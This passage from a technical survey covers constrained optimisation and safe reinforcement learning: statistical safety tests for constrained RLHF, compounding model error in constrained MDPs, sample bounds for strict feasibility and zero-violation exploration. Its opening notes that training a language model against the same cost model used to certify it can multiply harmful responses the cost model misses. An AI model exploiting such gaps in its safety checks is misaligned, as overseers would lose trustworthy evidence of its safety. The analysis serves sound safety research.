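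In 30 trials with a small language model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches bad candidates. The method was also compared with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has no margin or final test, at five increasingly strict limits. It met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest. The comparison used a single trial at each limit.

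The guarantee concerns the cost model's scores, and training optimises against the same scores that the test uses. Testing on fresh prompts can show whether the average score is below the limit, but it can't detect harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmless. Optimisation may make such responses more common, for the same reason that a solver finds the places where a reactor model is wrong.

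The limit is also hard to interpret. The cost model learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the more harmful one. These comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would fit the data equally well. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so an average cost of zero doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm.

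The cost model from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) classified 786 responses as safe. Human experts agreed about 714 of them (91%) and judged the other 72 unsafe. These responses came from a language model trained against a different cost model. A language model trained against this one might produce more unsafe responses that the cost model classifies as safe.

Chittepu and colleagues provide some independent evidence by using GPT-4, a language model that took no part in the training, to compare responses to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated their method's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties.

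### Who can check, and how often?

Testing a chosen action requires a way to check whether it is truly feasible. For the reactor and the water network, simulators provide that check, so the certificates apply to real equipment only as far as the simulators are accurate. Other constraints have no simulator. Ovalle and colleagues also studied food baskets that had to be palatable to the people receiving them. They had no independent way to check palatability, so they trained a neural network on all 5,000 available baskets and treated its predictions as the truth. The resulting success rate measures how well one learned model agrees with another. For a drug combination, checking whether the dose is too toxic may mean giving it to patients.

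Passing a test also becomes weaker evidence of safety when developers test repeatedly. Suppose every candidate is just beyond the limit, so that each has a 5% chance of passing. A developer who keeps revising the candidate and testing it on new data has a 64% chance of seeing an infeasible one pass within 20 attempts. Reusing the same test data can raise that chance further, because the developer can adjust the candidate to the particular cases in which it failed.

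A developer who plans for repeated testing needs only a moderately larger margin. If the developer allows 20 attempts and wants an overall error probability of 5%, each attempt can have an error probability of 0.25%, which raises the margin from 1.645 to 2.8 standard errors. This works even if the developer reuses the same test data and revises the candidate after each failure, as long as the developer stops at the first success and until then learns only that a candidate failed, not by how much or in which cases.

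## How do errors add up when decisions are made in sequence?

When a plan has many steps, the same estimation error can enter at every step. Suppose a pump has to last 100 days until its next service. Each morning an operator sets it to full speed or half speed. Full speed earns twice as much, but the pump may fail, and a failed pump earns nothing until the service. The company accepts at most a 30% chance of failure over the 100 days.

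This is a small *constrained Markov decision process*, the standard model of sequential decisions with a limit. It has states (working or failed), actions (full or half speed) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for the current state and action. *Markov* means these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. Each step has a reward and a cost, and the decision-maker looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit. Here the cost is 1 on the day the pump fails and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure.

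Suppose half speed never causes a failure, and the records show three failures in 1,000 days at full speed. The operators estimate a risk of 0.3% a day. If they run the pump at full speed for all 100 days, it survives with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 74%, so the estimated risk of failure is 26%. But if the true risk is 0.5% a day, the probability of survival is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, and the risk of failure is 39%. An error of 0.2 percentage points a day becomes an error of 13 points over the 100 days, which is more than the four points of apparent slack under the 30% limit. At the true risk, the operators could run the pump at full speed on only 71 of the 100 days and stay within that limit.

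The daily risk is 67% higher than estimated and the 100-day risk is 52% higher, so the error has not grown in relative terms. It still matters because the limit applies to the total risk, and the operators use the same wrong estimate every day, so the daily errors can't cancel.

An estimate this far off is quite likely. With a true risk of 0.5%, about a quarter of all 1,000-day records would contain three failures or fewer. To estimate the 100-day risk to within three percentage points with 90% confidence, the operators would need about 55,000 days of data, or 150 pumps running for a year.

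### Planning as a linear program

If the transition probabilities are known, finding the best policy is a linear program. This is not obvious, because the pump's chance of survival is a product of daily probabilities, and products are not linear. The solution is to optimise over how often each state and action occur together. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with an occurrence after t steps counting as γᵗ. The *discount factor* γ is usually slightly below 1, so later steps count less. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, give the program, which for a limit on cost reads:

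maximise Σ μ(s, a) × r(s, a)

subject to Σ μ(s, a) × c(s, a) ≤ b

and, for every state s, Σₐ μ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) × μ(s′, a′)

with every μ(s, a) at least zero. Here r and c are the reward and cost of one step, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The last equation is a balance, in which visits to a state equal starts there plus arrivals. To recover the policy, the decision-maker divides μ(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of taking action a there. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) credits the method to Altman (1999), and notes that the best policy may have to randomise. For processes that run forever without discounting, *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*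 (2020) uses the long-run share of time spent on each pair instead.

The transition probabilities appear only in the balance equations, so an error in them changes which values of μ the program allows. The pump has a deadline, so the day is part of the state and γ is 1. With an estimated daily risk of 0.3%, the program allows a solution with an average of 86.5 working days at full speed and 0.003 × 86.5 = 0.26 failures. If the true risk is 0.5%, no policy can achieve this. The operators control only the policy, and running at full speed every day would give an average of 78.8 working days and 0.39 failures.

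The decision-maker can also make the transition probabilities variables in the program, restricted to a confidence set, as *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (2022) does. The problem stays linear, but the solution uses the most favourable probabilities in the set. This keeps the best policy among the candidates, which helps someone who is still gathering data, but it is the opposite of a safety margin. Operators who want a margin and believe the daily risk could be as high as 0.5% should allow only 71 days at full speed.

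### How fast the error can grow

The general result on accumulating errors is the *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh (2002). Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, the costs are known, and the model misplaces at most a fraction η of the probability at each step. For the pump, η is 0.002, because the model assigns 0.2% of the probability to "working" when it belongs to "failed". For any policy, the calculated and true total costs then differ by at most

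γη / (1 − γ)²

The quantity 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears squared because the model can make an error at each of those steps, and each error can affect the cost of all later steps. The largest possible total cost is also 1/(1 − γ), so the error as a share of that total grows only in proportion to the horizon.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this bound can be far too pessimistic. Its usual proof lets the model misplace a new fraction η at every step, even after it has already misplaced all the probability there is. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions overlap. At least a fraction 1 − η of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − η)ᵗ. The resulting bound on the error in total cost is

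1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − η))

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99, when the total cost cannot exceed 100.

| Probability misplaced per step (η) | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The two bounds nearly agree for small errors, but as errors grow, the standard bound soon exceeds the largest possible error. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the newer bound, so no formula using only η and γ can improve on it. Their case compares two versions of a process, one that stays in a state forever and one that has a small chance at each step of leaving it permanently.

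The pump has the same structure. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a simpler bound, under which the predicted distribution is off by at most H × η after H steps. For the pump, that is 20 percentage points. Tracking the overlap lowers the bound to 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 points. The actual error was 13 points. It would have reached the 18-point bound if the operators had estimated a risk of zero and the true risk had been 0.2% a day.

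The lemma holds for every policy at once, including the one an optimiser picks, so the selection effect does not invalidate it. But it requires the model to be accurate for every state and action, including those the data barely cover. The survey also gives a version for a model that is accurate on average over its training data, with a second term in the bound for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

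Learned models sometimes do much worse over long runs than these bounds suggest. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the cause is probably the one-step error itself rather than its accumulation, since growth in proportion to the horizon is the best one can hope for in general. A model that misplaced little probability would mostly predict observations that can occur. But a model can do well on another measure of error and still predict impossible observations, and the lemma then gives no useful bound.

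### How much data does a feasible policy take?

Vaswani and colleagues ask how many observed transitions a learner needs to find a good policy. They assume a simulator that can start from any state and action and draw the next state at random. The answer depends on what counts as success:

- Under *relaxed feasibility*, the policy's value may fall short of the best by at most ε, and it may break the limit by at most ε.
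- Under *strict feasibility*, its value may again fall short by at most ε, but it may not break the limit at all.

Both requirements must hold with high probability over the data. Strict feasibility limits the expected cost, so the pump could still fail, but its true failure risk would be at most 30%.

With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of transitions needed are

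relaxed: S × A / ((1 − γ)³ × ε²)

strict: S × A / ((1 − γ)⁵ × ε² × ρ²)

where ρ is the *Slater margin*, the largest slack that any policy can leave. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The strict one is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ρ)². Since 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total cost, (1 − γ)ρ is the Slater margin as a share of that total. If even the most cautious policy leaves slack of only 10% of the total, strict feasibility takes about 100 times as much data. If it leaves 1%, the factor is 10,000.

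Vaswani and colleagues show where this factor comes from using a choice between two options. In a version with costs, a fast route earns 100, a slow one earns nothing, and the limit on expected cost is 10. The fast route's cost is above the limit by ρ and the slow route's is below it by ρ, so the best policy takes each half the time and earns 50. Suppose the decision-maker overestimates the slow route's cost by 0.1 and knows everything else exactly.

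| Slater margin (ρ) | True cost of the fast and slow routes | Estimated cost of the slow route | Share of trips on the fast route | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 and 9 | 9.1 | 47% | 47 |
| 0.2 | 10.2 and 9.8 | 9.9 | 33% | 33 |
| 0.1 | 10.1 and 9.9 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The same small error removes 3 units of reward in the first case and all 50 in the last. An error in the other direction violates the constraint only slightly. If the decision-maker underestimates the slow route's cost by 0.1, the true expected cost exceeds the limit by about 0.05 when ρ is 1, and by about 0.03 when ρ is 0.1. Relaxed feasibility permits this violation. Strict feasibility requires a safety margin to prevent it, and a margin of this size has much the same effect as the overestimate in the table.

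The argument works for any constrained Markov decision process. To gain slack of Δ, the decision-maker can mix the best policy with the most cautious one, which has slack ρ, using the cautious one with probability Δ/ρ. This sacrifices at most a fraction Δ/ρ of the largest possible reward, 1/(1 − γ). To keep the loss below ε, the margin Δ can be at most ε(1 − γ)ρ. The margin must also cover the estimation error, so that error can be no larger than ε(1 − γ)ρ, whereas an error of about ε is small enough under relaxed feasibility. Because the error shrinks like 1/√n, reducing it from ε to ε(1 − γ)ρ takes 1/((1 − γ)ρ)² times as much data.

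Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this factor in the worst case. Their algorithm uses the same steps for strict and relaxed feasibility and changes only the limit. It tightens the limit slightly for strict feasibility, and for relaxed feasibility it loosens the limit so that an estimation error doesn't rule out the truly best policy. The learner doesn't have to know ρ in advance because it can estimate ρ to within 20% from a preliminary round of sampling.

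Later work finds the same gap between relaxed and strict feasibility in other settings. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) studies problems with too many states to list, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of m known features. The sample bounds depend on m instead of the number of states, and are m²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for relaxed feasibility and m²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ρ²) for strict feasibility. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies processes that run forever, using the average reward and cost per step. It proves that strict feasibility again requires 1/ρ² times as much data and that this is unavoidable, where ρ is the slack per step on a scale from 0 to 1.

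*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives bounds on the number of samples needed to learn a policy under K constraints. The bounds grow in proportion to K when small violations are allowed and to K³ when none are. The cubic growth may only reflect their method, since they cite an earlier algorithm for the strict case whose bound grows in proportion to K, though it grows faster with the horizon.

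All these figures are for a learner that can sample any state at will. A learner without a simulator has to reach a state by acting, and may break the constraint on the way.

### Caution from one error, violations from another

Whether errors lead to violations also depends on where they enter the calculation. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, using a simulated body that had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disc or leaving a square area. Their planner uses the *cross-entropy method*, which draws many random action sequences, keeps the best few, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The planner then carries out the first few actions and plans again.

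The planner received different kinds of faulty information, with five runs for each kind. A negative distance in the table means the body entered the disc.

| What the planner used | Closest distance to the goal | Smallest distance to the disc | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact constraints and exact dynamics | 0.23 | 0.67 | Arrived safely |
| Constraints learned by a neural network | 0.23 | 0.68 | Arrived safely |
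| The same network, trained on half the area | 3.31 | 0.61 | Never arrived |
| Exact distances with random noise added | 3.94 | 1.00 | Never arrived |
| Exact constraints, speed wrong by 80% | 0.23 | −0.27 | Arrived, with violations in 3 of 5 runs |

Errors in the constraint signal made the planner too cautious because they indicated danger where there was none. When the planner had the wrong speed, it checked the constraints correctly but at positions the body would not occupy, so the body followed an unsafe path even though the planned one was safe.

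The second result is easy to generalise, since an exact constraint gives no protection if the predicted state is wrong. The first is less general, because a network that has seen half the area could just as well mistake dangerous places for safe ones. The effect of the noise probably depends on the planner judging each path by its worst step. If eight steps are equally safe, their lowest noisy reading is on average 1.4 standard deviations too low, so safe paths look dangerous.

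Results were mixed in a harder task, where the planner had to push a block using learned predictions of both the dynamics and the constraints. When avoiding an obstacle had priority over staying in a lane, learned predictions raised the share of steps that violated the obstacle constraint from 0.5% to 10.4%. When staying in the lane had priority, they lowered the share that violated the lane constraint from 10.3% to 3.2%.

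Noise has the opposite effect when a learner looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, examine methods that learn a *cost critic*, an estimate of the total future cost of each action in each state. When a policy exceeds its limit, such methods try to reduce the cost. A typical update sets the estimate for the current action to

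immediate cost + γ × (lowest estimated cost among the next actions)

When decisions are made in sequence, the selection effect makes the lowest estimate too low on average at every step, and each underestimate feeds into the estimates for earlier states. Suppose each of ten steps offers three equally costly actions and adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 to their estimates. The lowest of three estimates is on average 0.85 too low, so the estimate for the first step is about 8.5 too low on average. The random variation around that average partly cancels across steps and has a standard deviation of only 2.4, so an underestimate is almost certain.

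Gao and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 simulated runs of the current policy. For both established methods they examined, the estimates were consistently too low during training. Their remedy stores the unsafe states the learner has visited and adds a cost to similar states. The added cost depends on how far the critic's recent estimates were from the observed costs.

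On eight simulated navigation and running tasks, the remedy brought the bias close to zero and greatly reduced violations, with rewards similar to or better than those of the other methods. This supports the idea that underestimation causes many of the violations, but higher cost estimates would make any learner more cautious, which could also explain the reduction. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced the remedy with a fixed addition to every cost estimate. Rewards fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so general caution doesn't explain the improvement. However, the remedy can only recognise danger similar to what the learner has already met, so the learner has to enter some unsafe states first.

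## Can a learner explore without ever breaking a constraint?

Without a simulator, a learner finds out whether an action is safe by taking it, but a learner that must never break a constraint may take only actions it already knows are safe. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, illustrate this problem with a rover that collects rock samples on unfamiliar Martian terrain. At the start, the rover cannot certify any location as safe, so it has no basis for choosing a safe first move.

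### What the learner has to know in advance

Suppose a plant may release at most 10 kilograms of solvent a day on average. One of its two machine settings releases 8 kilograms a day and the other 14, but the operators don't know which is which. To be sure of staying within the limit, they would have to use each setting at least two thirds of the time, which is impossible. Every plan for the first day therefore breaks the limit in at least one of the two possible cases.

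Most algorithms that guarantee zero violation therefore start from a *baseline policy*, one the learner already knows is feasible. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) say that knowing such a policy is necessary, and they also assume that the learner knows its expected cost. The *baseline margin*, d, is the gap between that cost and the limit. If the plant's operators know which setting releases 8 kilograms, they have a baseline with a margin of 2.

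The baseline is often whatever a company already does, or a policy that works in a simulator. The learner takes the baseline's safety as given, based on past operation or trust in the simulator. If the supposed 8 kilograms are really 10.5, the plant breaks its limit from the first day. The learner also can't rely on following the baseline until it has an accurate model, because the baseline may never visit the states that a better policy would use.

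In most of this work, zero violation means that, with a stated probability such as 95%, the policy's expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, call such constraints hard, although the actual cost in a single episode can still exceed the limit by chance.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

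Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give the learner two opposite biases. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes. Each estimate has an error allowance that shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state.
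2. It adds a multiple of this allowance to every estimated reward, and another multiple to every estimated cost.
3. It discards every policy whose inflated expected cost is above the limit.
4. Among the remaining policies, it runs the one with the highest inflated reward.

The inflated costs keep the learner safe, and the inflated rewards lead it to try actions it has rarely taken. The allowance shrinks each time an action is tried, so the learner gradually stops favoring actions that turn out to be poor.

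The reward bonus has to be large because the inflated costs often exclude the truly best policy. A blend of that policy with the baseline still satisfies the constraint under the inflated costs. By the same reasoning as for strict feasibility, with d in place of ρ, blending reduces the reward by an amount at most proportional to 1/d. Liu and colleagues offset this loss with a term proportional to 1/d in the bonus. As a result, some permitted policy always has an estimated reward at least as high as the best policy's true reward. When the learner picks a policy that earns less than the best one, the shortfall comes from uncertainty, and running the policy reduces that uncertainty.

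At first the allowances are so large that even the baseline fails the test. The learner must then run only the baseline until the baseline's inflated cost falls below the midpoint between its known cost and the limit. Because the allowance shrinks like 1/√n, the number of baseline-only episodes grows like 1/d², so halving the margin d quadruples it.

Bura and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE, has a similar opening phase. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it lasts S²AH⁴/d² episodes for S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where d is the gap between the limit and the baseline cost. Their smallest test problem has three states, two actions and six steps, with a limit of 3 and a baseline cost of 0.6, so the formula gives about 4,000 episodes. In another problem, a device streams media from a wireless base station and may use the fast service only half the time. That problem has 21 states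 and ten steps, and the formula gives about 550,000 episodes.

Bura and colleagues implemented the algorithm of Liu and colleagues and found its performance "singularly bad", because it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. Their algorithm, DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism by requiring a policy to pass the cost test only under the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. It inflates costs enough to cover the difference between those probabilities and the true ones. Neither algorithm broke the constraint in 20 runs on each problem, but DOPE's regret levelled off much sooner. An algorithm without pessimism did break the constraint.

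DOPE had somewhat lower regret with less cautious baselines, even though the 1/d² formula gives them a longer opening phase. This is probably because a less cautious baseline earns more reward while the learner is using it, which the worst-case formulas don't include.

### Mixing a doubtful policy with the baseline

A learner can also try a policy before it knows the policy to be feasible, provided it does so rarely enough. Suppose the plant's baseline releases 8 kilograms a day, and new settings promise higher profits. The data so far are compatible with a release of up to 14 kilograms under the new settings. Each morning the operators pick one of the two at random, using the baseline with probability

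(w − b) / (w − β)

where w is the pessimistic cost of the new policy, b the limit and β the baseline's cost. Here this is (14 − 10)/(14 − 8), or 2/3. Even if the new settings release the full 14 kilograms, the expected release is 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 14 = 10. As data accumulate, the pessimistic estimate falls. At 11 kilograms the operators need the baseline on only a third of the days, and at 10 they can drop it.

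A smaller baseline margin means fewer trials:

| Baseline release (kg) | Baseline margin (d) | Share of days on the new settings | Baseline days per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 in 3 | 2 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 9 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 1 in 41 | 40 |

Zuo and Stradi describe S-OPS, an algorithm that uses this rule. It first picks a promising policy using optimistic cost estimates, so that estimation errors don't rule out the best one. It then calculates the mixing probability from pessimistic estimates. It tosses the coin once per episode and follows whichever policy the coin selects until the episode ends.

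The rule requires very little knowledge about the new policy. If the operators know only that no settings can release more than 100 kilograms a day, they can still try unknown settings on one day in 46. But if they can't bound the release at all, they can't try the new settings.

On days when the coin selects the new settings, the expected release may be 14 kilograms. The plan complies only because the limit applies to an average over both outcomes of the coin toss, so complying offers little protection if a single bad day can do lasting harm.

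### What zero violation costs in regret

Regret is the total value lost while learning, compared with the best feasible policy. With mixing, most of it comes from the episodes spent on the baseline. A policy that appears to exceed the limit by e needs e/d baseline episodes per trial. This apparent excess shrinks like 1/√n as the learner gathers data, so over T episodes the total apparent excess is of order √T, and the number of baseline episodes is of order √T/d.

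If d is small, the learner has this disadvantage throughout, even though the Slater margin ρ, the most slack any policy can leave, may be much larger. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a policy with a margin close to ρ and then uses it as the new baseline. During the search, it computes an optimistic estimate of ρ and the policy that would achieve it, then a pessimistic estimate of that policy's margin. It mixes the policy with the original baseline to stay safe and updates its estimates after each trial. The search ends when the pessimistic margin, or the original d, is at least half the optimistic estimate of ρ.

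With high probability, the expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode and the regret is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

The first term covers continued learning with a good baseline, and the second covers the one-time search for that baseline, done safely. The learner needs about 1/ρ² trials to measure a margin of size ρ. Over the search, the policies it tries appear to exceed the limit by at most about ρ on average, so each trial takes up to ρ/d baseline episodes. Multiplying this by the number of trials gives 1/(dρ).

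The table compares the zero-violation bounds that Zuo and Stradi list. It assumes small margins and leaves out logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. The last column assumes a million episodes, a baseline margin of 0.01 and a Slater margin of 0.1. These figures show how the bounds scale and don't predict actual losses.

| Algorithm | Order of the regret bound | Example |
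|---|---|---|
| OPB (one-step problems) | √T/d | 100,000 |
| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues) | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| DOPE+ (a successor to DOPE) | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, original analysis | √T/d² | 10,000,000 |
| S-OPS, Zuo and Stradi's analysis | √T/d | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 11,000 |
| SOLB (one-step problems) | √T/ρ | 10,000 |

If an episode can lose at most one unit of value, a million episodes can't produce a regret of ten million, so the original S-OPS bound is uninformative in this example. SOLB does slightly better than MA-OPS because its main analysis assumes the learner already knows the policy with the largest margin and doesn't have to search for it. MA-OPS, S-OPS and SOLB also allow the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while the other three assume rewards follow a fixed distribution. Another algorithm in the comparison, CV-OPS,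 needs no baseline but breaks the limit while it searches for one.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with a zero-violation guarantee can improve either term of their bound by more than logarithmic factors. Two constructions, which again use the numbers from the table, show why.

For the first term, suppose the best action costs either exactly the limit or 0.001 more. A million episodes are barely enough to tell these cases apart. To be safe in the second case, the learner must use the most cautious policy about 1% of the time, since 0.001/0.1 is 0.01. If the first case is true, it has wasted about 10,000 episodes.

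For the second term, suppose one of two unfamiliar actions has a margin of 0.1 and the other breaks the limit, and the learner doesn't know which is which. To be safe in either case, a policy can give the two actions a combined probability of only about d/ρ, or 10%. Telling the actions apart takes around 100 observations, so the learner stays with its poor baseline for about 1,000 episodes.

The first term agrees with what Vaswani and colleagues found for learners with a simulator. With a regret of √T/ρ, the average loss per episode falls to ε after 1/(ρ²ε²) episodes, and their sample size for strict feasibility depends on ρ and ε in the same way. Staying safe while learning therefore adds regret that depends on the baseline but doesn't grow with T.

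### Growing a safe region outward

If every action has to be safe, the learner can't choose at random between a safe action and a doubtful one. It can instead start from an action it knows to be safe and move outward in small steps, assuming that similar actions come about equally close to violating the constraint.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced an algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They tested it on movie recommendations and on therapeutic electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error range for every possible setting. The original version also uses a known bound on how fast the measured quantity can change from one setting to the next. It classifies a new setting as safe if this bound, applied from a setting already in the safe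 region, rules out a violation. It then measures the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might help enlarge the safe region.

Suppose a machine has whole-number settings, its cost must not exceed 10, and the cost changes by at most 1 from one setting to the next. Setting 0 costs 8, so settings 1 and 2 are safe. The operator tries setting 2 and finds that it costs 8.8, so setting 3 is also safe because it can cost at most 9.8. The operator then tries setting 3, which costs 9.4. Setting 4 could cost 10.4, so the operator stops there, even if setting 4 would actually cost 9.5 and earn far more.

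A dial with finer steps would help, because the operator could move on to 3.6. With noisy measurements the operator would have to use the upper end of each error range, and the region would grow more slowly. (If costs can change faster than the operator assumes, a setting that looks certified may be unsafe.)

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several constraints and proves that the safe region must grow after a finite number of measurements, unless it can't grow any further. The learner is therefore guaranteed to converge to the best setting in the largest region it can safely reach. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) calls this the natural objective for the problem. But the best reachable setting can be much worse than the best feasible one. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that with a poor starting region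 and cautious exploration, the algorithm may never leave that region and will find only the best point inside it.

Even a dial with arbitrarily small steps doesn't help if the feasible settings form separate regions. If settings 5 to 7 break the limit and settings 8 to 10 don't, a learner that starts at 0 never reaches 8. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to the control of thermoacoustic systems, notes this problem. *GoSafe* (2021) adds a global search that tries settings outside the current region and stops an experiment early if necessary. The search can reach other feasible regions, but only in systems where there is time to stop before breaking the limit.

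A rover also has to be able to reach a location by a safe path and leave it again. A flat crater floor is of no use if the rover can't climb back out. Murali and colleagues build both conditions into their safe region. On real Martian terrain data, their algorithm violated no constraints and found nearly three times as many safe locations as a method based on Gaussian processes, which missed much of the area that could be reached safely.

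Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study how far any such method can explore in systems without randomness, where the learner may act only inside a zone it can prove safe. Data from the zone improve the model, and the improved model enlarges the zone, until neither can improve the other and exploration ends. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it provide information about what lies outside, which requires an assumption such as a bound on how fast the system's behaviour can change. The zone may stop growing while it is still smaller than the true feasible zone, and the learner could then continue only under stronger assumptions.

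Baseline mixing avoids this limit because the learner occasionally runs policies that it can't certify as safe. This lets it reach a separate safe region, but it may violate a constraint on the way, and the violation won't show up in the average.

### Switching to the baseline during a run

The learner can also decide during an episode whether it needs the baseline. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data, which they call a policy prior. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the prior from then on. If the sum reaches the budget, the prior takes over.

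Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has cost 4 so far. If taking the next action and then following the prior could cost at most 5 more, the total would be at most 9, so the learner may proceed. If it could cost 7 more, the prior takes over immediately. Because the check comes before the action, the learner avoids situations where even the prior would exceed the budget, as long as the cost estimate is pessimistic.

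SOOPER plans new policies in a learned model of the environment. In this model, an episode ends as soon as the prior would have to step in, and the learner receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would collect from there. The learner therefore tries to outperform the prior without triggering it. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, even unrewarding ones, because a policy that looks too risky now may pass the check once the model is more accurate.

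Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode with high probability, and that its average loss per episode tends to zero. The proof assumes, among other things, that the learner knows how smooth the system is and that the model's error ranges are valid. In practice they train several neural networks and use their disagreement as the error range, so the tests are the main evidence that this version is safe. It stayed within the limit in all five simulated tasks in which the prior came from an inaccurate simulator. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within the safety limit throughout and finished with about twice as much reward as the prior.

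### How much caution costs in experiments

In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) measure how much a learner loses by staying close to a baseline. In each round, a system shows a user two items, such as search results or chatbot answers, and observes only which one the user prefers. An item's score is its probability of beating the best item available. After every round, the scores of the better item in each pair so far must add up to at least 1 − α times the total the baseline would have achieved.

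Because this constraint applies to a running total, the learner can build up a surplus before taking risks. Suppose α is 5% and the baseline always scores 0.4, so each round raises the required total by 0.38. Every round that includes the baseline then adds at least 0.02 to the surplus. A doubtful pair whose better item might score only 0.3 could reduce the surplus by 0.08, so the learner can try it after four baseline rounds without breaking the constraint.

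In those rounds, the learner pairs the baseline with an item it is uncertain about, because comparing the baseline with itself would teach it nothing. The constraint counts only the better item, so the pair satisfies the constraint however bad the uncertain item is, but the user may still see a useless answer.

Deb and colleagues compared their algorithms with unconstrained versions over 10,000 rounds and 50 simulated instances. The first experiment assumed that an item's utility is a weighted sum of its features, and the second used more general utility functions.

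| | Weighted-sum utilities | General utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Required share of the baseline's total score | 95% | 98% |
| Lowest share without the constraint | 83.9% | 86.2% |
| Lowest share with the constraint | 99.1% | 101.4% |
| Regret, relative to the unconstrained learner | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
| Regret of always using the baseline, relative to the unconstrained learner | 4.9 times | 6.6 times |

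The unconstrained learners were below the required share only for about the first 100 rounds in one case and the first 190 in the other. Caution increased regret by 39% in the first experiment, but never learning would have increased it far more. That gap widens over time because the regret from always using the baseline grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while in theory the regret added by caution does not grow with the number of rounds when utilities are weighted sums. In the second experiment, the cautious learner did at least as well as the unconstrained one when the requirement was 95% or looser, or when there were only ten items to choose from.

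A strict guarantee would probably require larger losses than these. Deb and colleagues tuned the error allowances to minimise regret while meeting the constraint, which in the first experiment shrank the allowances to a twentieth of their theoretical size. The guarantee doesn't cover allowances that small. The shares in the table are also averages over the 50 instances, so a single run could still have breached the constraint.

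Caution can also increase regret far more when the feedback, like these comparisons, never reveals the constrained quantity. Deb and colleagues prove that applying an established safety test for numerical rewards, unchanged, to such data can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their own test avoids this because it depends only on differences between items.

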